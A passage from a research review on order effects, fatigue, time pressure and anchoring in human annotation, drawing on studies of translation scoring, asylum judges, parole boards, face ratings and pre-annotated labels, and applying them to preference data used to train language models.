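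All of these values except −0.01 differ significantly from zero. The first two rows are in log-odds. If a worker has a 50% chance of giving a label after the opposite label, a coefficient of −0.567 means a 36% chance after the same label, and −0.169 means a 46% chance. With all workers included, neither task had a significant coefficient. The one for the order of events is printed as +0.198, although the text describes it as negative. Workers who click the same label throughout can hide other workers' tendency to alternate.

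Carry-over may have been weak for headlines because workers rated each one on seven qualities, so six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next. Each emotion also had only 1,000 ratings, which may have been too few to detect a small effect.

For translations, the coefficient of +0.030 means that a score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 3% of a standard deviation. Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still calibrating their scale at the start. Workers who had failed the quality checks showed no such decline.

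The regression probably understates the effect on translation scores. It measured quality by the average score from good workers, but all workers saw each batch in the same order, so that average included any carry-over they shared. Mathur and colleagues also compared scores directly and found that translations following a high-scoring one averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher than those following a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12. This comparison could overstate the effect because it does not adjust for the quality of the current translation, and good translations may have happened to follow good ones in the 12 fixed orders.

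Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. Each item then follows different items for different workers, so the shifts caused by the previous item average out like other noise. With 15 workers, the typical shift in the average score is about a quarter of the shift in a single score. With three workers, it is nearly 60%. Orders that balance which item follows which can reduce it further.

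The original design distorted comparisons between whole translation systems less, because their outputs appeared in random places and the shifts roughly cancelled out over many sentences. The scores of individual translations remained biased, and developers use these scores to train automatic metrics. Someone could also lower a rival system's score by placing its output after bad translations.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

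Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that professionals also tend to alternate. They studied 150,357 decisions by American asylum judges, an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed real applications, and about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires on whether a pitch was a strike or a ball.

| Decision | Change after a previous yes | A larger effect |
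|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum | −0.5 percentage points | −3.3 points for consecutive cases of the same type on the same day, among judges without extreme grant rates |
| Approving a loan, with flat pay | −8 points | −23 points among officers with moderate approval rates |
| Calling a strike | −0.9 points | −2.1 points after two strikes rather than two balls, with no uncalled pitch in between |

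Carry-over reverses a fraction of about −2β₁a(1 − a) of decisions, where a is the overall approval rate. That is 1.6% of decisions for the larger asylum effect and 9% for the larger loan effect. With stronger rewards for accuracy, the effect among moderate loan officers fell from 23 percentage points to 5.

Asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in order of arrival. A surge of strong claims from one country would therefore make neighbouring decisions more alike, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. In the loan experiment, however, the mix of files could itself produce alternation. Most sessions contained four sound loans and two bad ones, so an officer who never made a mistake would approve 60% of files after an approval and 80% after a rejection. But controlling for each loan's true quality hardly changed the results. Officers also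 alternated less when they were paid more for accuracy, even though the higher pay gave them more reason to exploit the fixed mix if they had noticed it.

Cameras had recorded where each pitch went, so the regression could compare umpires' calls on pitches in the same place. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. As with the position term, a small bias has the most effect when the choice is close.

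Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after granting one claim, a judge expects the next to be weaker before reading it. Under a contrast effect, the judge would instead see the new claim as weaker by comparing it with the last one. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues added the previous case's estimated quality to the regression for judges and loan officers. It had no reliable effect once they accounted for the previous decision, which suggests that the decision mattered more than the quality of the case. However, the decision may have been a better measure of quality than the estimate. Umpires were also slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike, which fits a contrast effect.

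Umpires reversed themselves more after correct calls than after wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were making up for earlier mistakes.

### Successive ratings of faces and photographs

Ratings of faces make it easier to separate an item's quality from its label, because researchers can measure a face's attractiveness using other people's ratings. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, analysed data from 25 women who rated 80 male faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8. Their regression included both influences:

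Rₜ = β₀ + β₁Sₜ + β₂Rₜ₋₁ + β₃Sₜ₋₁ + error,

where R is a participant's rating and S is the face's average rating from a separate group. Each extra point that a woman gave to the previous face raised her next rating by 0.21. Each extra point of that face's value lowered it by 0.23. The rating therefore had an assimilative effect and the face had a contrastive one.

The two effects nearly cancel. When a face's value was one point higher, its own rating was about 1.09 points higher, which would raise the next rating by 0.23 and offset the contrast effect. A regression on the previous face's value alone would therefore have shown almost no effect.

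Drift in a rater's standard could produce the same figures without any carry-over. A rater in a generous mood for a few minutes gives high ratings to several faces in a row. The amount by which the previous rating exceeds that face's value indicates this mood. Because that amount is the rating minus the value, the previous rating gets a positive coefficient in the regression and the previous value gets a negative one of similar size.

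*Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments* (Pegors, Mattar and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that is less open to this objection. People alternated between rating how dark one person's hair was and how attractive the next person was. As Huang and colleagues describe the results, the attractiveness rating went up after a high hair rating, but went down if the person whose hair they had just rated was attractive. A generous mood could explain the first effect but not the second, since nobody had rated that person's attractiveness.

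Huang and colleagues also alternated faces with ringtones. Each face's rating still shifted towards the rating of the ringtone before it, but the ringtone's quality had no detectable effect. In another experiment, the women spoke their ratings instead of pressing keys, and the previous rating had a somewhat weaker effect (p = 0.057). Repeating a finger movement may therefore contribute to assimilation, but it can't explain the assimilation that remains when people speak.

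Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, tested liking more directly. Sixteen students rated 30 neutral photographs twice, once after a photograph that another group had liked and once after one that the group had not liked. The neutral photographs scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked one. Because the researchers chose which photograph came first, drift in the students' rating standards cannot easily explain this assimilation toward the previous photograph.

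### When two items look alike

Four explanations of carry-over make different predictions about similar items.

| Explanation | Usual effect | When the two items look alike |
|---|---|---|
| People expect labels to alternate | Away from the previous label | Stronger alternation, because the items seem part of one run |
| The last item serves as a standard | Away from its quality | Contrast, because the items are easy to compare |
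| People repeat a motor response | Towards the previous label | No change |
| People look for similarity or difference | Either | Assimilation; contrast if the items look different |

The idea that similarity leads to assimilation comes from a model of comparison that the psychologist Thomas Mußweiler proposed in 2003. As Chang and colleagues describe it, people show assimilation when they focus on what two items have in common, and contrast when they focus on the differences. *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) proposed that judges assimilate a performance to the one before, and found this in gymnastics scores. Competition scores alone are weak evidence, because coaches save their best gymnasts for last, so consecutive gymnasts may score alike because they are similar in ability. A more informative experiment, described in *Sequential Effects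 in Judgements of Attractiveness*, found that gymnastics judges showed assimilation when they believed that successive gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed that the countries differed.

Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, report assimilation between consecutive faces of the same sex but not between consecutive faces of different sexes.

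Asylum decisions show the reverse, with the tendency to alternate about three times as strong when successive applicants had the same nationality, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* also found contrast at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where pairs of divers scored better after a poor performance by the preceding pair than after a good one. Similarity seems to strengthen carry-over in several settings, but it does not reliably determine its direction.

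The direction of the effect also varies within each type of answer. Mathur and colleagues found alternation with two labels, but *Love at second sight* found that 16 women making yes-or-no judgments were more likely to call a face attractive after an attractive one. Mathur and colleagues found assimilation with a slider, but the diving judges, who also used a scale, showed contrast.

### Carry-over between preference labels

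No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether one preference label affects the next. The nearest results concern other effects. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that people scored an audio clip lower when it appeared beside a better one, but this is a contrast effect within a single comparison. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and speech, notes that earlier work on preference annotation had not examined the effects of time on task.

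Comparing two responses should give some protection against contrast with the previous pair. If an excellent pair makes both of the next responses seem worse by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. But the annotator's last choice could still matter. Someone who has just clicked left might click left again out of habit, or expect the right-hand response to be better this time. An extra term can represent this:

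P(left chosen) = σ(Δ + δ + βx),

where x is 1 if the annotator chose left last time and −1 if they chose right. With β = −0.2, δ = 0 and two equally good responses, the left one wins 45% of the time after a left choice and 55% after a right choice. Left still wins half of all choices, so the position share would not reveal the effect.

A project can estimate β if it recorded the order in which each annotator saw the pairs. It also needs to control for each annotator's tendency to pick one side, because differences between annotators would also make β positive.

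## Fatigue, time pressure and drift within a session

An annotator's hundredth label can differ from the first even if the items are equally good and no item influences the next. At least four changes can cause this:

- Annotators learn the task and make fewer mistakes.
- They tire and make more.
- They change their standard, such as how rude a message must be before they call it hateful, but apply it as carefully as before.
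- Some annotators leave, so the later labels come from a different mix of people.

### Telling the four changes apart

Plotting labels against time is not enough to distinguish these changes. In the invented example below, annotators mark tweets as hateful or harmless, and 30% of the tweets are actually hateful.

| | Hateful tweets marked hateful | Harmless tweets marked hateful | All tweets marked hateful |
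|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| After learning | 95% | 5% | 32% |
| After tiring | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| After raising the bar for "hateful" | 80% | 4% | 27% |

The fall from 34% to 32% in the last column happened because the annotators became more accurate, but without the other two columns it could be mistaken for a change of standard. Control items, whose correct labels are known in advance, provide the figures in those two columns. Learning reduces both kinds of mistake, tiring increases both, and a change of standard reduces one kind while increasing the other. The project should place the controls at random through the session, and use several of equal difficulty because annotators may recognise one they have seen before. It should also shuffle the ordinary items, because otherwise the later ones may differ from the earlier ones.

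Average accuracy can change during a session because some annotators quit, and controls alone do not show who left. Suppose half of 100 annotators label 90% of items correctly and the other half only 60%, for an average of 75%. Even if nobody learns or tires, the average rises to 85% if 40 of the less accurate annotators quit and falls to 65% if 40 of the more accurate ones do. Comparing each person's late labels with their early ones solves this problem, but only for the people who stayed. They may be the ones who tire least, so the comparison could understate how much a longer session would affect everyone.

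Response times are useful mainly alongside accuracy, because practice and carelessness both make people faster, but only carelessness should also make them less accurate. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that online workers doing short writing tasks finished simple ones faster after another task of the same type. A worker who speeds up during a run of similar items may therefore be working as carefully as before.

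### Hate speech labels in one pass or two

Some of the best evidence from annotation comes from an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 Americans recruited online labelled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned versions of the task. Two versions asked about hate speech and offensive language on alternating screens. Another two had people answer one question for all their tweets, then the other question for the same tweets.

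| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Alternating, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

When annotators made two passes, they used each label less often in the second. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 points for hate speech. Question order alone does not seem to explain the larger difference, since it changed the share of offensive labels by only 0.3 points when the questions alternated.

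Fatigue could explain the result if tired people tend to answer "no". But people in the second pass had also seen every tweet before, which may have made the tweets less shocking, and they had just spent up to 50 screens thinking about a different definition. Giving people new tweets in the second pass would remove familiarity as an explanation.

Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as an explanation for a related result. They trained language models on the labels and tested how well the models predicted labels from each version. The models predicted offensive language labels from the second pass less accurately than those from the first, which would be expected if tired annotators labelled less consistently. However, hate speech labels showed no similar pattern, and fatigue should have affected both.

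In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study the order of the tweets rather than the questions. They found that people's judgments changed with tweet order, but a change over a session could come from learning, fatigue or a shifting standard.

### The parole boards

The most famous evidence for fatigue in judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, for around six minutes each, and took two food breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the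 end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier option of leaving things as they are. Rulings in a prisoner's favour did seem to take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for the others, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The decline in favourable rulings remained after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the crime, earlier prison terms, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme.

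This interpretation holds only if weaker cases did not tend to come later in a session. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did not, because the order depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. To check this, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed attorneys, a parole judge and others, examined 227 further decisions, and concluded that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without an attorney, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last.

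The original researchers replied that the decline persisted after they accounted for whether a prisoner had an attorney. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

Glöckner also showed that a similar decline could appear even if the cases came in random order and the judge never tired. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real data. The simulated judge always ruled correctly, but had about an hour per session and saved any case that looked too long to finish for the start of the next session.

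With 15 minutes left, nearly every case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is then

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The share of favourable rulings therefore fell towards zero over a session. It jumped to about 45% at the start of the next session because postponed cases were more likely than average to end in a favourable ruling. The judge only needed to know roughly how long a case would take, not how it would end.

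It is less clear how much of the real decline this explains. If judges could not foresee how long a case would take, Glöckner's simulation produced a decline only when he also made successive rulings slightly correlated and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done for its graph. That decline was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 60 in the real data. He estimates that planning and missing cases could account for 15 to 45 points of the real decline. These factors do not easily explain why the first rulings of the day were so favourable.

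Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the whole 60-point decline. Glöckner calculates that the decline equals 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested whether mental effort weakens self-control afterwards, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations among 2,142 participants, which was indistinguishable from zero. Judges may tire more than people in a laboratory, but probably not enough to account for this difference. The parole data are compatible with some fatigue, but they cannot show how much.

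Annotation projects can produce the same artefact if annotators stop after an hour, skip long items or let them expire, because the last items they complete will then be shorter than average. In a preference dataset, these might be pairs of brief answers to easy questions, and the labels would change even if the annotators' judgement did not change. A project can avoid this by fixing each person's list in advance, recording which items they skipped, and comparing only positions that everyone reached.

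### Voters and loan officers

Elections allow a cleaner comparison because many people vote on the same contest after different numbers of earlier ones. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared votes on the same contest across ballots that listed different numbers of local issues before it. Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or choose the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, there would be 8% fewer abstentions, and 6% of the propositions studied would have passed instead of failing.

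This study compares votes on the same contest, so unlike the parole study, it does not depend on early and late cases being equally strong. Its results still depend on voters with long ballots being otherwise similar to voters with short ones. Voters can also abstain without penalty and may know little about the later contests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to paid annotators.

The banking study *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines credit officers who receive cases from an electronic queue and cannot choose their order. It checks whether the time of day predicted how often customers repaid their loans, which would suggest that riskier applications arrived at certain hours. It argues that the objections about case order and long cases do not apply to its data. Annotation projects could likewise check whether late items differ in length, topic or source before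 attributing any change to fatigue.

The voters' drift towards the first candidate suggests that tiring can change the size of a position effect. One possible reason is that tired people take in less of the difference between the options. If c is the fraction they take in, the earlier formula becomes

P(first chosen) = σ(cΔ + δ).

Suppose that one response is better than the other by one point and comes first half the time, and that δ is 0.2. An annotator who takes in the whole difference (c = 1) chooses the better response 73% of the time and the first one 54% of the time. If c falls to 0.25, these figures become 56% and 55%. A project that monitored only how often annotators chose the first response would therefore miss almost all of the loss of information about quality.

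### Time pressure

Time pressure could lower c in a fresh annotator too. An annotator with 30 seconds to compare two long answers may judge them by their opening paragraphs, or read one and skim the other. Skimming only one answer would also change δ, because the annotator would know much more about the other.

Passersby in the sock experiment favoured the right-hand pair only when hurried. Choosing socks involves almost no reading, so the result is little help in predicting which of two long responses would benefit when annotators are hurried.

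Time pressure is easier to study than fatigue because a project can assign time limits at random. If half the annotators get one minute per pair and the others get three, a difference in their answers cannot be due to some annotators choosing to hurry. Each group should see every pair in both orders so that researchers can estimate both c and δ. The project also needs to count unfinished pairs. If it discards them, the one-minute group will be left with a larger share of short and easy pairs, and time pressure may appear less harmful than it is.

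Observed response times are a poor substitute for an experiment that varies time pressure. Annotators answer easy pairs faster and agree on them more often, so quick answers may look more reliable than slow ones even if rushing makes annotators less accurate.

### A proposed audit of annotators' states

Time on task may matter less than what annotators have been reading. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that hours of distressing material could strain annotators who provide preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Strained annotators would then come to favour responses that immediately comfort and validate the user and are slow to redirect them.

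The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new measurements of human annotators, and its numbers are illustrative. If strain affects a fraction f of labels and raises the chance of choosing a comforting response by m for those labels, the average chance rises by fm. With f = 20% and m = 15 percentage points, a comforting response that should win 50% of the time wins 53%, and a reward model that fits this perfectly gives it an advantage of about 0.12 in log-odds.

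Collecting more labels does not remove a shift like this, because the shift goes in the same direction each time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish it from the similar errors that annotators may make when they share an employer and a workload. If the correlation between the judgments of colleagues in groups of 200 is 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. This correlation makes averages less precise but does not shift them up or down. Nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators.

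The argument's arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence that f and m are large enough to matter. Reports of severe strain come mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. It is unclear how often these people also compare chatbot responses, or whether strain changes their preferences when they do.

The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies do not publish. Other predictions concern the responses of finished models. Outsiders can examine these, but a comforting style could also come from a company's deliberate choices or from instructions added after training. Even with the labelling records, a researcher would have to compare each annotator's earlier and later labels, because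 the people most distressed by the work may quit first.

For datasets with timestamps, the audit would look for changes in preference within a session, after a run of sensitive prompts, or across many annotators at once. It would then check whether the changes remain after accounting for the topic, the model that wrote the responses and any new instructions. If the labels stay stable, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

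### Breaks, shorter sessions and control items

Arguments for breaks often cite the study of parole boards, in which favourable rulings became more common again after each meal. This is weak evidence, because Glöckner's simulation of a judge who never tires also produced a recovery, and the real judges decided when to stop. A project could test breaks by assigning them at random after, say, 20, 40 or 60 items and comparing accuracy on control items just before and just after. A break might help tired annotators but slow others down, if the extra speed that Cai and colleagues found on runs of similar tasks disappears after an interruption.

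Shorter sessions limit fatigue, but a larger share of the labels then comes from annotators who are still getting used to the task. In Mathur and colleagues' translation study, carry-over among the good workers was strongest at that stage. Halving sessions could therefore make the labels worse if annotators have to recalibrate each time. Starting each session with practice items and discarding them might reduce this problem.

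There is better evidence for using control items to find careless annotators. In the same study, workers who failed the quality checks were much more prone to carry-over. But a test at the start cannot detect someone who becomes careless an hour later, and removing annotators who fail does not correct shifting standards among the careful ones.

Preference tasks have the further difficulty that many pairs have no correct answer. A project can show some pairs again and measure how often people repeat their choice, but even attentive people often change their minds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 80% to 70%, it would need roughly 290 repeated pairs near the start of sessions and another 290 near the end. This is practical for a large project, since 50 annotators would each need only about six at each end. But it is too many repeated pairs to detect a single annotator's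 decline in one session.

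## Anchoring on suggested labels, pre-annotations and displayed scores

An answer already on the screen can influence annotators even when they are not tired or hurried. Many projects fill in labels before annotators start, because correcting a label should take less time than choosing one. Others show a model's score or other people's judgments beside each item.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined the term "anchoring" in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). According to *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), they showed that an uninformative number can bias people's numerical estimates. People have no good reason to move their estimates towards such a number. The effect of suggested labels is harder to assess because the labels are often right, so annotators should sometimes change their minds after seeing one.

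### Copying a suggestion or learning from it

Higher accuracy does not show that annotators have learned anything from the suggestions. Suppose an annotator copies the suggestion for a fraction f of items and ignores it for the rest. If s is the accuracy of the suggestions and a is the annotator's own accuracy, then

accuracy = fs + (1 − f)a.

With a = 70%, s = 90% and f = 50%, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, although the annotator did not read half the items. The harm appears only on items where the suggestion is wrong, where accuracy falls from 70% to 35%. An annotator who checked each suggestion properly would stay near 70% on those items, so a researcher has to look at how annotators respond to wrong suggestions to tell the two behaviors apart.

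Copying also distorts two figures that projects use to judge their data. In the next example, there are two possible labels, and the suggesting system and each annotator are independently right 80% of the time.

| | No suggestions shown | Annotators copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 76% |
| The system's label matches an annotator's | 68% | 84% |

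The labels in the second column are no better, but annotators agree more because they copied the same suggestions. The system also seems much more accurate if the project uses the annotators' labels as the answer key.

### Correcting a parser's output

Linguists have built many of their datasets by correcting automatic output. In the early 1990s, researchers building the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, compared this method with labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on from scratch. They concluded that correction was faster and produced better, more consistent labels. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's labels, but anchoring on the program's labels would also increase agreement.

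In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010), Fort and Sagot found that pre-tagged text influenced how annotators worked, but they measured no clear bias in the labels, according to Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*.

Berzak and colleagues designed an experiment that could detect such a bias. Five students with months of annotation experience labelled 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one randomly chosen student labelled the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed those labels. A third corrected the output of Turbo and a fourth corrected the output of RBG, both of which are parsers, programs that analyse sentence structure. The last three students did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were given. This gave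 three answer keys for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each one. The table shows the percentage of words for which a parser gave the same grammatical link and label as the key.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed by another person | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.16% | 84.86% |
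| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers scored almost equally on the human key, but each beat the other on the key made from its own output. A researcher who had used either parser-based key would have picked the wrong parser as better or exaggerated a tiny difference. Each parser also scored higher on the other's key than on the human key, probably because the two parsers made some of the same choices and reviewers left them unchanged.

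A higher score would be harmless if the reviewers had accepted only analyses as good as their own. To check this, the fifth student, acting as judge, ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. Where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, the judges preferred the human key's label in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Reviewers had therefore accepted many labels that an equally trained colleague considered worse. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were nearly evenly split on two types of label and preferred the human key's label in 58% of cases on the third.

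The quality comparison somewhat favours the human key, because two people worked on it and only one worked on each of the others. But this cannot explain why each parser did best on its own key, since both parser-based keys had one reviewer.

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) reports more favourable results for pre-annotation. Annotators who worked from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as those who started from a parser's output, with about the same accuracy. Pre-annotation also made the labels more consistent, which the study attributes to the parser's influence on annotators' judgments. Average accuracy can stay the same if annotators accept some of the parser's mistakes but make fewer of their own.

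### Suggested labels for opinions

Beck and colleagues asked 21 German-speaking students with no annotation experience to label tweets about measures against Covid-19 as unrelated, neutral, supportive or critical. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. A third saw the same suggestions at first, then suggestions from a version of the model retrained on each student's own answers.

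Every student labelled 140 new tweets and 60 control tweets from the expert set. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Group | Agreement on control tweets | Accuracy on control tweets | Accuracy of the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% | – |
| Fixed suggestions | 0.78 | 91% | 97% |
| Retrained suggestions | 0.65 | 83% | 94% |

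The students with suggestions did much better, but the last column shows why this is weak evidence of learning. The control tweets came from the set used to train the model, so nearly all the suggestions for them were right. A student who copied every fixed suggestion would have scored 97%, higher than the students who thought about them. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time, which is closer to how accurate its suggestions for new tweets would have been.

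Students in the second group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting with time. They often corrected the model when it mistook an unrelated tweet for a comment on government measures. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so we can't tell how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. Beck and colleagues removed one student who had accepted almost everything, spending less than a second on each tweet. This is reasonable when building a dataset, but it makes the remaining students look more careful than the people a project would recruit.

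In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found a much stronger anchoring effect in a larger experiment with recent language models. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main part used 200 excerpts about vaccine decisions in New York and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some participants saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text attributed to AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

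The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators also chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce this effect. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model labels against each set of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unwanted labels. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

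GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. When annotators worked alone, the majority found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, compared with 19 when they saw the suggestions. That moved reliance on data from the rarest personal motivation to joint second most common.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. People who worked alone often disagreed with each other, and with 20 labels to consider, they may have missed some that fitted. Comparing the GPT-4 group's labels with the Llama group's would help. If each group moved towards its own model's labels where the two models differed, as the parser reviewers did, the choice of model affected the labels, and at most one group's labels could be right in those cases.

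### Error marks on translations

Translation errors are less a matter of taste, so researchers can insert some deliberately. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired professional translators to mark errors in German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and they chose the final score without a suggested one.

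With assistance, the average number of error marks per translation rose from 0.45 to 1.63, and the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, perhaps because the marks drew attention to faults. The correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Zouhar and colleagues consider this a sign of better annotation, but scores would also become more alike if the marks lowered everyone's opinion of the same translations.

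To see whether annotators relied too much on the tool, the researchers damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. For example, one damaged translation said that a meeting had been postponed "squirrels are never". Annotators with assistance marked the damaged words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, so the tool did not stop them from looking. But they scored the damaged version below the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for annotators without assistance.

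These checks cover errors that the tool missed. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested the opposite mistake by marking correct words as major errors. They hid these false marks among real ones in one document per language pair and asked professional translators to revise them. The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The median translator working on German kept 13.5%, but one kept 78.8%. The researchers placed the false marks at random on words nobody had objected to, so more believable ones would probably survive more often.

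Riley and colleagues also found evidence that revising existing marks can improve them. They measured how often translators from separate groups agreed on which of two translations was better. When both groups had revised earlier human marks, agreement rose from about 57% to 65% for English–German and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English. A shared suggestion cannot explain the increase, because the groups had started from different people's marks. Revising automatic marks generally helped too, but the translators had already marked the same texts from scratch, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the texts a second time.

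### Time saved and bias introduced

| Study | Change in time with suggestions | Change in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* | About 40% less | More consistent, with similar accuracy |
| Zouhar and colleagues | 58 to 52 seconds per segment | Average score 5.1 points lower |
| Riley and colleagues | 12% less for Chinese–English, 2% less for English–German | 12.8% and 24.8% of false marks kept |
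| Schroeder and colleagues | 54 seconds to between 66 and 79 | Overlap with GPT-4 up from 40% to at least 81% |

Suggestions saved the most time in parsing, where an annotator would otherwise have to specify the structure of every sentence. They saved little when most of the work was reading. The last row shows no saving, but its times include an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so they are not evidence that suggestions slow people down. Zouhar and colleagues also report that the time per error mark fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but this measure is less useful because the tool supplied most of the marks.

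Annotators comparing two chatbot responses spend most of their time reading, since recording a choice takes one click. Suggesting a winner could therefore save much time only if annotators read less, which is also when they would be most likely to copy a wrong suggestion.

### Scores and markers on the screen

A displayed number, such as the task scores in the robotics study, can influence people without suggesting a label. If m is the first item's displayed score minus the second's, and α is how strongly people follow the difference, then

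P(first chosen) = σ(Δ + δ + αm).

Swapping the order of the items does not cancel the pull of displayed scores, so a project that shows annotators its reward model's scores may train the next model partly on the last one's mistakes. If each point of displayed difference adds α = 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing the higher-scored response, a one-point difference makes annotators choose that response 57% of the time when they like both equally.

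Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) advise task designers to ask whether a task reveals how others have judged an item. They cite research in which seeing other workers' answers affected relevance judgments. They also use "anchoring" for the effect of an earlier item that serves as a standard, which this report treats as carry-over.

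Even a person's own scores might become anchors. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100, but Kirk and colleagues hid it to avoid anchoring and to stop scores in one conversation from depending on those in another. *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the dataset, gives the same reason for hiding the number.

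Hiding the number is easy and makes it harder for someone to reason that a response deserves 75 because the last one got 70. But people can still remember roughly where they left the slider, and Kirk and colleagues do not report a comparison with visible numbers. Assigning hidden and visible numbers at random would show whether hiding them affects the scores.

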